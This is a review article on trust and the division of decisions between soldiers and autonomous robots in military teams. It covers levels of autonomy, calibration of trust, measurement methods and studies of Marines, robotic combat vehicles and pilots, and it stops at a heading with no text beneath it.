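# Trust, communication and decision-making between humans and autonomous robots in military teams

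## How people and robots divide work in a military unit

In a human–robot military team, soldiers, sailors or aircrew share a task with robots and depend on them to finish it. An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses some of its own actions, such as taking a path around a ditch or marking a shape in a camera image as a possible vehicle. The operator directs or supervises one or more robots during a task. The commander has authority over the unit and is responsible for what it does, including the actions of its robots.

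Autonomous robots shift some soldiers from operating machines to supervising them. A soldier supervising a self-driving truck, for example, has to decide when to leave it alone and when to step in, often without knowing exactly what its sensors have picked up. That decision depends partly on the messages that pass between the soldier and the truck, and partly on trust, which is the soldier's attitude that the truck will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed.

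Researchers distinguish automation from autonomy. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes automation as carrying out a narrow task that a designer has programmed in advance, while a person supervises. An autonomous machine has some authority to direct its own actions and can respond to situations outside its original design. For example, a pilot treats an autopilot as one of the aircraft's controls, much like choosing a floor in an elevator, but would probably recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted human wingman, though the pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases. Lyons and colleagues offer this as an argument, not a measurement, and they concede that the distinction is partly subjective, since both machines run on algorithms. The two machines differ in how easily the pilot can predict and check what they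 will do next.

### Three levels of autonomy

A squad that has to find out whether anyone is inside a two-story building might send a small tracked robot with a camera and a radio.

Under remote control, an operator drives the robot from behind a wall. The robot carries the camera and moves as directed, while the operator interprets the video, makes every decision and can stop the robot by letting go of the stick. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes remote control as still the predominant military use of robots. It leaves little doubt about who did what, but it ties up an operator, who has to watch a screen instead of the street.

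Supervised autonomy frees some of the operator's attention. The operator marks the ground floor on a map, and the robot plans its own route, drives it and flags anything that looks like a person. Both observe, the robot through its sensors and the operator through what it transmits. The robot decides how to move, while the operator makes the decisions that the squad leader has reserved for a human, such as whether to enter a room with someone in it. The operator can also halt the robot at any moment while the radio link holds.

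With delegated autonomy, the person makes their main decisions before the robot leaves. The squad leader sets a purpose (establish whether the building is occupied) and some limits (stay off the upper floor, return within twenty minutes). Officers do much the same under mission command, which leaves the method to subordinates. Behind thick walls, the robot may have no radio contact. It then does all the observing and chooses every action itself, including which rooms to skip. The squad leader can't call it back until contact returns, so only the boundary and the time limit constrain it in the meantime.

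Hepworth and colleagues note general agreement that autonomy is a spectrum. A robot can move along it within a single mission, as this robot does if it loses its signal at the door.

A second vocabulary for the same arrangements builds on the picture of a control loop:

- A person is *in* the loop when the machine cannot take a given action until the person approves it.
- A person is *on* the loop when the machine goes ahead by itself while the person watches and can interrupt.
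- A person is *out of* the loop when the machine acts and nobody can approve or interrupt the action in time.

These phrases describe one action at a time, and applying them to a whole machine causes much confusion. If the scout steers itself but waits for permission to enter an occupied room, its operator is on the loop for steering and in the loop for entry. It is hard to assess an assurance that a system "keeps a human in the loop" without knowing which action the assurance covers.

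Not every autonomous robot is an autonomous weapon. The most commonly cited definition, which Hepworth and colleagues take from a 2023 US Department of Defense directive, covers a system that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human input. A robot that crosses a forest unaided but cannot fire without an order falls outside this definition.

### The decision cycle and the OODA loop

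The loop in those phrases is a repeated decision cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Its best-known military version is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and theorist. The squad observes when it receives a picture of a dark shape in a doorway, and orients by working out whether the shape is a resident, an armed man or a coat on a hook. The squad leader then decides whether to wait, withdraw or send the robot closer. The robot's movement is the act, and it changes what the camera picks up, so the cycle begins again. Boyd was interested in competition, where a side that completes its cycles faster than its opponent keeps changing the situation before the opponent has finished reacting to the last change.

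Lyons and colleagues draw on a list of functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These functions closely match Boyd's steps. A designer can automate any of them and leave the others to people. Orienting often draws on knowledge that a camera can't supply, such as a neighbor's remark that a family still lives on the ground floor.

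The division of work affects how long a task takes, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the robot needs 4 seconds to detect and classify a shape, the radio takes 1 second each way, and the operator needs 24 seconds to study the picture and approve the next move, one cycle lasts 30 seconds. Software that detects and classifies ten times faster cuts this to 26.4 seconds, only 12 percent less, because the operator accounts for most of the time.

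If the operator is on the loop instead, the robot moves as soon as it has classified the shape, at second 4. An order to stop still takes 26 seconds (1 + 24 + 1), so it reaches the robot at second 30. The operator can cut short a move that takes a minute, but a two-second move is over before the order arrives, which in practice leaves the operator out of the loop.

Deciding which steps go to people and which go to robots is a matter of command and control. Command is the authority to make decisions and the responsibility for those decisions. Control is narrower and means directing how subordinates carry out orders. The squad leader commands the scouting mission at all three levels of autonomy, but the robot's movements are closely controlled only at the first.

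### What units were doing in 2026

On October 15, 2026, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, sent four uncrewed ground vehicles across a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky, to look for a simulated enemy (Campbell and Slayton, 2026, *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*). An operator received satellite imagery of a possible threat and ordered the vehicles to investigate. One climbed a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a potential target and stopped. Two more vehicles advanced in support, and a simulated rocket then struck a target about 300 yards away.

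Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, told reporters that the vehicles in a Pentagon test move and detect targets by themselves but do not fire until a human gives the order, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026). The lead vehicle also carried a drone for inspecting a target or delivering explosives, and the operator could review what the vehicles had found before deciding whether to launch it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also quotes the rule that the operator "has to approve any type of engagement". The operator is therefore in the loop for the use of force and, at most, on the loop for movement.

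Campbell and Slayton say that U.S. European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe, requested the test to learn whether such vehicles could find enemy forces ahead of its troops. Tom's Hardware attributes the request to European allies. The test provides modest evidence about teamwork because one person held approval authority over four vehicles on a range where nobody was shooting back or jamming the radio, and a busier fight could bring several detections at once. DARPA planned another test for December to gather soldiers' reactions.

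The vehicles came out of RACER, a DARPA program for driving off-road without a human driver. Gregory's team had spent about five years on the software, aiming to drive nearly as fast as a human. Army engineers had already found another use for the technology in breaching, which means opening a lane through mines, wire or other obstacles. *RACER's finish line* (DARPA, 2026) reports that the 36th Engineer Brigade used the program's heavy vehicle in a breaching demonstration at Fort Hood, Texas, in October 2025. Breaching is among the deadliest jobs in ground combat because the enemy usually has the obstacle under observation and fire.

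The Project Sandhills trials, held at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from August 17 to 28, 2026, also focused on breaching. Allums (2026), in *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*, describes soldiers and industry developers working together under the 20th Engineer Brigade. ("Attritable" means cheap enough to lose.) The brigade's commander, Col. Jeff Burges, told reporters the purpose: "Gone are the days of a soldier running with a grapnel hook" (Axios, *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"*, 2026).

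Driving was the main task the machines at Fort Bragg did on their own. A Ford F-250 pickup positioned a line charge, a long explosive that clears a path when it detonates. Roaten reports in *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles* that an F-250 at a Sandhills event ran AutoDrive, self-driving software from the company Forterra. People did more of the work in air operations. Oliverio (2026) reports in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* that soldiers operated small Bumblebee drones and planned their flight routes. A turret for shooting down or disabling enemy drones also needed a person's authorization before it could act. The engineers wanted this defense because cheap attack drones, now common in Ukraine, could wreck a breaching vehicle before it reached the obstacle.

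Both trials involved few machines. Oliverio relays an argument by two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, that autonomy matters only when a brigade has enough robots, on enough missions, to change how the whole brigade fights. That many robots would also multiply the approvals people have to give. The Army is moving toward wider use of autonomous robots. In July 2026 it chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields under fire, with autonomous control beyond the operator's line of sight, and it planned an assessment for early 2027.

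The US Air Force has also flown autonomous aircraft alongside crewed fighters during a training event at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to *Autonomous Systems*, a page from DSIAC, a Pentagon information center. That demonstration does not establish that pilots in any air force now routinely direct uncrewed wingmen. The US Army lists the teaming of crewed and uncrewed systems among its priorities for purchase and fielding by fiscal 2028, Oliverio reports.

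### What separates military from civilian teams

Much of what engineers know about civilian robots also applies to military ones. Hepworth and colleagues point out that searching a field for weeds, or a disaster site for survivors, has much in common with surveillance, but they argue that three features set military teams apart: the intent to harm, an adversary who interferes, and the pressure to decide faster than the enemy. Each of these also occurs in civilian work. Police officers use force, banks face fraudsters who adapt, and ambulance dispatchers work under time pressure. Combat combines all three, and simulator experiments with civilian volunteers can reproduce that combination only faintly.

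A military unit may use a robot to injure people on purpose, so an injury is not always a failure, as it would be with a warehouse robot. Someone has to judge whether a particular person is a lawful target at that moment, and the squad can err by firing on a resident or by not firing on a gunman. Hepworth and colleagues infer that robots used as an extension of force need high levels of assurance and accountability. They add that supervising such a robot is itself a source of stress on the battlefield.

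An adversary trying to make the team fail can jam the scout robot's radio, hang a decoy in a window or shoot the operator. A robot's good record in training is then a weaker guide to how it will perform next, because the adversary is looking for conditions in which it breaks down. Jamming especially affects the choice between levels of autonomy. A remote-controlled robot needs a continuous link that carries a lot of data, and it becomes useless when the link is lost. A robot with delegated autonomy can continue the mission without the link, but nobody can call it off.

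Pressure for speed has the same effect. *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026) reports that during Haraka Storm, an exercise in Kenya, the British Army connected two tracked robots directly to its digital targeting network for the first time and used them as forward scouts. The tenfold gain is in speed, and a faster cycle can also deliver a wrong target sooner. In the invented example of the scouting robot, faster sensing alone cut the cycle time by 12 percent. If people account for a similar share of the time in a real targeting cycle, a tenfold gain has to come mostly from reducing the time they spend passing on reports, reading them and deciding.

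Hepworth and colleagues conclude that direct human control cancels the advantage of speed, and that a force that wants this advantage must command its robots instead of controlling them. This conclusion is too sweeping for some tasks. At Fort Knox, the lead vehicle detected something, stopped and waited, and a scout on a hillside may lose little by waiting half a minute. When an attack drone is a few seconds away, a turret cannot wait that long, yet at Fort Bragg the turret was the machine that needed a person's authorization.

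## Trust, reliance and the difference between them

A rule can require a soldier to authorize every shot from a turret but leave open how closely the soldier looks at the screen before doing so. A soldier who trusts the turret may approve its reports of incoming drones at a glance, while one who distrusts it may want to find the drone in the sky first, and by then the drone may have arrived. Both are in the loop and using the turret, so an observer who only counted button presses could miss the difference.

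### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behavior

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which several later military studies build on, defines trust as an attitude a person holds when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. This definition covers trust in other people as well as in machines. If a soldier doesn't depend on a robot for anything, the question of trusting it doesn't arise.

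Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to act, or as the act itself. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, which Lee and See describe as the most widely used, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. Lee and See prefer to separate these steps, using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. A squad leader may believe that a scout robot found the right doorway in nine of ten rehearsals, feel well disposed toward it as a result, intend to send it ahead next time, and then send it. In this sequence, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behavior. Workload, lack of time or a direct order can affect whether trust leads to reliance.

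A soldier ordered to follow a robot they distrust relies on it without trusting it. Lee and See describe the reverse, in which operators trust an automated system and intend to use it but don't have time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. For example, a sergeant may trust the small drone in their rucksack but leave it there because the firefight will be over before the drone is airborne.

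Confidence is harder to separate from trust, and some authors equate the two. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, define trust in a human–machine team as the person's confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its job. But confidence is an estimate, which a person can make with nothing at stake. An engineer behind a barrier may be certain that a robot will brake before a ditch. On Lee and See's definition, that certainty becomes trust only when the engineer has something to lose, for instance by standing in the ditch. Self-confidence is also distinct from trust. An operator who trusts a robot's driving may still take the controls because they think they drive better.

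The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trustworthiness as a property and trust as an attitude that ideally goes to those who have it. Here, the property belongs to the machine. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew trusted an automated navigation system that was not trustworthy. The system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See also mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that were at least more trustworthy than the operators believed, and so lost much of their potential benefit.

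### Performance trust and moral trust

People trust one another for different reasons. A soldier may trust a medic's skill but not the medic's honesty. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe a questionnaire meant to measure such differences for robots as well as people. They expected two kinds of trust, one in an agent's ability to complete a task and one in its not putting you at risk. When participants placed 62 trust-related words on a scale between the two, the ratings fell into four clusters: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. In a follow-up, participants sorted 32 words into those four categories or "other," and 51 to 88 percent agreed on where the top words in each category belonged.

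The reliable and capable clusters make up performance trust, and the sincere and ethical clusters make up moral trust. HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) reproduces the 16-item version of the questionnaire, which has four items for each cluster. The reliable items include "predictable" and "consistent", the capable items include "skilled" and "meticulous", the sincere items include "candid", and the ethical items include "has integrity".

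The evidence for dividing trust into two broad kinds is stronger than the evidence for dividing it more finely. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 words into bins that they named themselves. A fifth group, benevolence, emerged in addition to the original four, so the current version of the questionnaire has five scales. Yet Malle and Ullman report that when people rate an actual robot or person, the scales correlate strongly and the answers usually reduce to two factors. Ullman and Malle (2019) had found much the same with 798 participants in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*. They varied the robot's situation, the dimension of trust at issue and whether the robot's behavior changed for better or worse. Ratings changed on all four scales, but the pattern fitted two kinds of trust better than four.

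Whether moral trust can apply to a robot is disputed, and ordinary speech doesn't resolve the question. The philosopher Viehoff (2023) observes that people readily say they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route or don't trust a robot vacuum to clean the apartment properly. Both remarks are about performance, however, not integrity.

Many philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, which they look for in the other party's motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Annette Baier's test for telling the two apart, which is how a person may fittingly react when things go wrong. When an alarm clock we rely on breaks, we may be disappointed, but it hasn't betrayed us, because betrayal is possible only where we counted on someone's goodwill. By this test, a robot that leads a squad into a minefield has failed them as the clock did but hasn't betrayed them,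 however bitter they feel. Other philosophers hold that trusting someone is simply judging the risk of relying on them to be low. This view applies easily to robots, but critics complain that it does so only because it no longer distinguishes trust from reliance.

Participants in Malle and Ullman's studies could mark any item "Does Not Fit" instead of rating it, and they did so more often for simple robots, especially on the moral scales. So people do not give moral ratings to just any machine. Their moral ratings of more complex robots show how people think about those robots, but not whether the robots have the moral qualities being rated.

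Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the military case for keeping the moral dimension of trust. A targeting system might find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them every time but take no account of nearby civilians. It would be capable and reliable, but a lawful commander should be wary of it. A second system might strike less dependably because its designers built in safeguards that hold it back when bystanders are at risk. Wood argues that asking which of the two is "more trustworthy" treats a question with several parts as a single one, and that the answer also depends on the mission. A peacekeeping force may find a highly lethal drone useless and alarming, while a regular unit fighting another army may think well of the same machine.

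Restraint near civilians and candor are arguably forms of reliability, because engineers can specify and test both. Once the specification includes restraint, a system that shows it every time is reliable at a better-defined task. A test can also expose a robot that reports 95 percent certainty but is right 60 percent of the time, which misleads its operator without any intent to deceive. Wood's distinction is still useful in practice, because a test that records only hits will miss both a lack of restraint and false certainty. Motive, however, cannot be reduced to performance. If soldiers feel betrayed by a weapon that ignored civilians, the people who could have betrayed them are the ones who designed it, tested it or sent it into a village. Lee and See leave room for this because they base trust on a machine's purpose as well as its performance and the process by which it works. By purpose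 they mean what the designers built the machine to do and whether the operator is using it for that.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a machine and how well it performs in the situation at hand. People who trust a machine more than its performance warrants (overtrust) can end up relying on it when they shouldn't, while those who trust it less than its performance warrants (undertrust) can leave a good machine idle. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust," but a person can trust a machine a good deal and still undertrust it.

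An invented example shows why calibration matters more than the amount of trust. A robot identifies vehicles correctly 90 percent of the time in open ground and 60 percent of the time in woodland, where branches hide the outlines. The operator, working alone, is correct 75 percent of the time in both. Suppose they meet 100 vehicles in each kind of terrain.

- If the operator always accepts the robot's answer, the team gets 90 + 60 = 150 right, or 75 percent.
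- If the operator never accepts it, the team gets 75 + 75 = 150 right, which is also 75 percent.
- If the operator accepts it only in the open, the team gets 90 + 75 = 165 right, or 82.5 percent.
- If the operator has it backwards and accepts it only in woodland, the team gets 75 + 60 = 135 right, or 67.5 percent.

Most operators accept some of the robot's answers and overrule others. Let *a* be the share the operator accepts in the open and *b* the share accepted in woodland, and assume that within each terrain the operator can't tell the robot's good answers from its bad ones. Accuracy is then 75 + 15*a* percent in the open and 75 − 15*b* percent in woodland. Overall accuracy is 75 + 7.5(*a* − *b*) percent, so it depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*. An operator who accepts 80 percent of answers in the open and 20 percent in woodland reaches 79.5 percent. An operator who accepts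 the same share in both terrains, whether 80 percent or 20 percent, reaches 75 percent. Training that raised this operator's trust in the robot equally in both terrains would therefore not change the team's accuracy.

In Lee and See's terms, the better operator's trust has high resolution and high specificity. Trust has high resolution when a large change in the machine's capability produces a correspondingly large change in trust. Trust that falls only slightly when the robot drops from 90 to 60 percent has low resolution. Trust has high specificity when it applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole. An operator whose trust has high temporal specificity becomes warier as the robot passes the tree line, without waiting for a string of mistakes.

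The robot's average accuracy is a poor guide if the terrain changes. If three in four vehicles are in woodland, an operator who always accepts the robot's answers is right 67.5 percent of the time, one who never accepts them is still right 75 percent of the time, and one who accepts them only in the open is right 78.75 percent of the time. An enemy who knows the robot's weakness will hide vehicles in woodland. The example also treats all errors as equally bad, which no commander would. Mistaking a civilian truck for a military one may do far more harm than the reverse, so an operator might reasonably double-check certain answers from the robot even in open country.

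Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people inclined to trust automation were better at noticing its failures. Participants monitored automation of constant reliability, and those who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but say the idea needs further study.

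### Three ways to measure trust

Konaev and colleagues sort the methods for measuring trust into surveys, behavior and signals from the body. All three are indirect to some degree, and they can give conflicting results for the same person.

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude most directly, because people report it themselves, but they also interrupt the work. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, point out that researchers often hand them out only after trials lasting several minutes, so one score has to represent the whole trial. An operator's trust in a robot may have risen, fallen and partly recovered during that time.

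A trust scale also depends on who answered the questions when it was built. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, a US Army project, object that the standard questionnaires rest mainly on data from civilians or from young service members with little operational experience. To develop a questionnaire for soldiers with AI-enabled weapons, they collected trust data from 114 soldiers at six events that ranged from a tabletop wargame to live fire. Some questions asked soldiers to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for jobs such as giving covering fire or avoiding friendly fire. The first version did not work well. The answers split into four factors. In one, positively worded questions about trust had negative loadings, and Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that it may not be a clear measure of trust. They attribute the problems partly to confusing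 questions and questions that asked two things at once.

Behavior is easier to record without interrupting anyone. A researcher can count how often an operator overrides the robot, glances at its camera feed or takes back the controls. These counts measure reliance or vigilance, and researchers have to infer trust from them. Rindfuss and colleagues warn that workload, fatigue and awareness of the situation also drive these actions. An operator who stops checking the robot because of exhaustion, or because of an order in a military unit, can produce the same data as one who has come to trust it.

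Researchers may be able to measure trust continuously from bodily signals. In an experiment by Rindfuss and colleagues, 12 civilians supervised a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements, while sensors recorded their heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, brain activity and gaze. Over four sessions they worked with four versions of the system. Two versions were right 84 percent of the time and two were right 67 percent of the time. Within each pair, one gave explanations in natural language and the other in terse, robotic phrases. The participants rated their trust on sliders as they worked, which produced 2,304 observations. A statistical model that combined the sensor readings with button clicks and background questionnaires accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in trust ratings on trials not used to fit it.

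That is a good result for a quantity that can change within minutes. But the unseen trials came from the same 12 people, so the result doesn't establish that the model works for other people. The model was also trained to predict the slider rating, so if a soldier's rating is wrong because they misread the question or want to please the researcher, it learns to predict the wrong rating. On a battlefield, a soldier's heart may also race for many reasons other than distrust of the robot.

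### Marines and a robot at Camp Lejeune

Researchers from the US Naval Postgraduate School took a robot to an urban training range at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, to find out whether Marines would trust a robot more if they had trained it themselves (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020, *This is my robot*). The training took place in a video game because such robots are too expensive and too hard to maintain for an infantry battalion to practice with daily. The experiment began as the master's thesis of Daniel Yurkovich, a Marine major, who undertook it because soldiers and Marines often doubt autonomous systems and so leave them unused (Yurkovich, 2020, *This Is My Robot*).

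Forty infantry Marines, from lance corporals to sergeants, took part, all drawn from an advanced infantry course. The researchers had planned on more, but bad weather ended the week early. Each Marine first did a timed block-counting exercise on a screen, then played the game, steering a virtual copy of a small tracked robot. Nineteen used the game to "train" the robot, which would supposedly learn from how they played. The other 21 used it only to learn what an off-the-shelf robot could do, and were told that a leading Silicon Valley firm had written the robot's software.

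The Marine then chose whether the real robot should scout a courtyard and clear a building autonomously or under remote control. Anyone who chose remote control learned that it was malfunctioning, so the robot always went in "autonomously." While the robot worked, the Marine counted blocks again, a task that stood in for the radio calls and coordination that occupy a squad leader. The Marine could look at the robot's camera feed at any time, and eye-tracking glasses recorded each look. At the end, the Marine decided when to send a fire team across the courtyard and filled in a trust questionnaire.

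A hidden researcher drove the robot throughout, so the robot had not learned anything. In the training group, the researcher imitated the habits each Marine had shown in the game, while in the other group the researcher followed one fixed script.

| Measure | Marines who "trained" the robot | Marines with the off-the-shelf robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode | 12 of 19 (63%) | 9 of 21 (43%) | 0.167 |
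| Trust questionnaire (7 = highest) | 4.79 | 4.96 | 0.75 |
| Looks at the robot's camera feed | 37.2 | 36.6 | 0.82 |
| Extra time on the counting task | 92,876 | 54,434 | 0.47 |
| Time spent in the game | 1,150 | 898 | 0.029 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the last row is below that threshold. Training the robot made Marines spend 28 percent longer on the same game tasks. It did not measurably change their trust, glances or performance on the second task, and the group that had trained its robot scored slightly lower on the questionnaire. Yurkovich and colleagues give no units for the times, but milliseconds for the counting task and seconds for the game would be sensible. The game would then have lasted about 19 minutes for the group that trained its robot and 15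 for the other.

The effect on game time is also smaller than the paper reports. Yurkovich and colleagues give a standardized effect of 3.0, which would be enormous, but the spread they list for each group fits the test result only if those figures are standard errors, not standard deviations. The test result corresponds to a difference of roughly two-thirds to one standard deviation. They interpret the extra time as a possible "IKEA effect," in which people value a thing more because they helped build it. These Marines may also have played more carefully because they believed the robot would copy them.

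Among the other results, the choice of mode is the most suggestive. A gap of 20 percentage points would matter to a battalion deciding what to buy, but a sample of 40 is too small to establish it. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need more than 70 Marines in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that size.

Nineteen of the 40 Marines asked for remote control but did not get it, so they relied on a robot running in the autonomous mode they had turned down. Their average trust score was 4.69, against 5.04 for those who had chosen autonomy, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Yurkovich and colleagues suggest that these Marines may have trusted the robot less to begin with, or may have marked it down because its remote control had apparently broken. Without a suitable questionnaire before the task, the study could not distinguish between these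 explanations.

It is also unclear how much trust the situation called for. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, and nobody at Camp Lejeune risked losing anything except some pride. Yurkovich and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding competition, with rewards and penalties, to a future version.

The paper's conclusion includes the sentence "There were no indications or trends on trust." In the Naval Postgraduate School's news story, *NPS Researchers, Marines Explore the Trust Factor in Human-Machine Teaming*, Christian Fitzpatrick, one of the researchers, says the team concluded that Marines involved in development from the start would trust an uncrewed system more in real operations, but the paper has no such finding.

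### Gunnery with robotic combat vehicles

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Army experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Soldiers riding inside modified armored vehicles commanded and judged real uncrewed vehicles that carried live ammunition. Twelve soldiers from one platoon took part. Four crewed the two control vehicles, and the other eight formed four crews for the robotic vehicles, each with an operator, who drove, and a gunner. They practiced in simulation and then on the vehicles before the evaluation.

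Army evaluators scored each robotic vehicle crew on a series of target engagements, and a crew needed 70 points out of 100 to qualify on each one. Brewer and colleagues list seven engagements for each of the four crews, which together earned qualifying scores on 23 of the 28. Two crews qualified on all seven, and a third qualified on six after scoring zero on its first. The fourth crew, the least experienced, qualified on three and scored zero on three others because it was slow to spot and engage targets.

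The questionnaires gave a much less flattering picture.

| Average rating | Control vehicle operators | Control vehicle gunners | Robotic vehicle operators | Robotic vehicle gunners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in cameras and other awareness systems (0–100) | 52.3 | 42.9 | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| Robotic vehicle is trustworthy (1–7) | not asked | not asked | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Robotic vehicle is safe (1–7) | not asked | not asked | 1.86 | 3.67 |
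| Robotic vehicle is intelligent (1–7) | not asked | not asked | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Robotic vehicle's autonomous capability (1–7) | not asked | not asked | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| Gunnery questionnaire (1–5) | 2.15 | 2.66 | 2.97 | 3.34 |

Every average rating of the robotic vehicle was below 4, the neutral point. The lowest came from the operators, who were most involved with its self-driving. The averages are based on a handful of people who disagreed widely, with standard deviations around 30 on the 100-point scale, so the exact order of the four roles means little.

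The soldiers also chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology despite substantial training. The scores and the ratings are therefore compatible, because a crew that steers and aims manually can shoot well even if it thinks poorly of the vehicle's autonomy. Its score reflects the crew's skill at least as much as the machine's. An army that looked only at the gunnery results might have concluded that the human–robot team was working.

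Brewer and colleagues' leading explanation is that the technology was at an early stage of development and completely new to its users. A fair amount of evidence supports this. For safety reasons, the vehicles could travel only at limited speed in autonomous mode, so operators under time pressure had a good reason to drive manually. The displays had technical faults. In the reviews after each exercise, soldiers said they were unsure how reliable the systems were, and Brewer and colleagues add that the systems may not have shown clearly what was happening when they failed. If the autonomy was slow and faulty, ratings below 2 out of 7 may have been well calibrated, and the soldiers who switched it off were right to do so.

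The experiment can't confirm this, because it had no mature vehicle for comparison and Brewer and colleagues give no error rate for the autonomy. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether the soldiers undertrusted the vehicle or judged it accurately. The explanation also combines two causes that need different remedies. Better engineering can fix an immature vehicle, but soldiers only become familiar with it through practice, and even a flawless vehicle would be new to the next platoon that received it. The gunners rated the vehicle's self-driving as poor although they never used it, and Brewer and colleagues think they may have picked up the view from the operator beside them. Opinions that spread this way could persist after the faults behind them are fixed.

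Some weapons were still immature several years later. One live-fire session that Mezzacappa and colleagues describe ended when all three drones had broken. At another event, an armed four-legged robot malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers were able to zero the weapon and complete a round of practice. Vehicle autonomy has improved since 2020, as DARPA's test at Fort Knox in October 2026 showed. DARPA's RACER software was meant to remove obstacles like the speed limit at Fort Carson. Soldiers' ratings of those newer vehicles would test Brewer and colleagues' explanation better than the 2020 data can, especially if the researchers also recorded how often the autonomy failed.

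Brewer and colleagues also tried a measure that needed no questionnaire. They transcribed four gunnery runs and counted the crews' perception words, such as "look," "heard" and "saw." These made up about 6 to 8 percent of the talk on most runs but about 4 percent on the lowest-scoring run, compared with about 2.7 percent in ordinary writing and conversation. With only four runs, the result is tentative and needs further study, and it relates more directly to how well a crew works together than to whether the crew trusts the vehicle.

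### Pilots and AI-flown aircraft

A pilot aboard an aircraft flown by software is more exposed than a soldier who commands a robot from another vehicle. In the best-known trials, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified fighter, in dogfights over Edwards Air Force Base, California, with safety pilots on board who could switch the AI off. The pilots never had to do so during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This is an encouraging record of reliance on the software, but it does not show whether the pilots were relaxed or stayed ready to intervene throughout each flight.

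Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, measured trust more directly, in research partly funded by the same DARPA program. Pilots flew live combat maneuvers in an aircraft under simulated control by autonomous agents. They had to divide their attention between watching the autonomy and doing other tasks from the same combat scenario. Smith and Schnell recorded gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust, with and without a system that helped pilots decide where to look. With the system, trust and task performance rose and mental workload fell.

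Published data on pilots' trust do exist from real flight, with its physical strain, but they concern the effect of an attention aid, which is a narrower question than whether pilots trust AI to fly. An increase in trust is also desirable only if the autonomy deserves it. As with the vehicles in the woodland example, trust should rise where the machine performs well and fall where it performs badly, and a study can show whether this happens only if the machine sometimes fails.

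PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulator study in which each fighter pilot supervised four uncrewed wingmen through six scenarios, reported any odd behavior and picked one aircraft to strike a ground target. In four scenarios one wingman made errors, and in the other two all of them performed perfectly. When one wingman made errors, a pilot with well-calibrated trust would keep relying on the other three and give the strike to one of them, while a pilot whose trust lacked specificity might lose trust in all four.

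*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines how trust forms, holds or declines over time in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot's hands on the controls. Most of the team work for Ribbit, a Toronto company, and the rest for Canada's defense research agency and air force. They interpret what happened during normal autonomous flight using several existing models, including one built on Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. The paper is a case study of flights on which the autonomy behaved as intended, so it is more useful for understanding how trust builds up than how it breaks.

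## Mathematical models of one person's changing trust

Mathematical models use a rule to estimate how a person's trust changes after each success or failure during a task, which a single questionnaire score cannot show. A designer could use such a rule to predict how a crew will react to an early fault, and a robot could use it to estimate its operator's trust without stopping to ask.

### Trust with a memory

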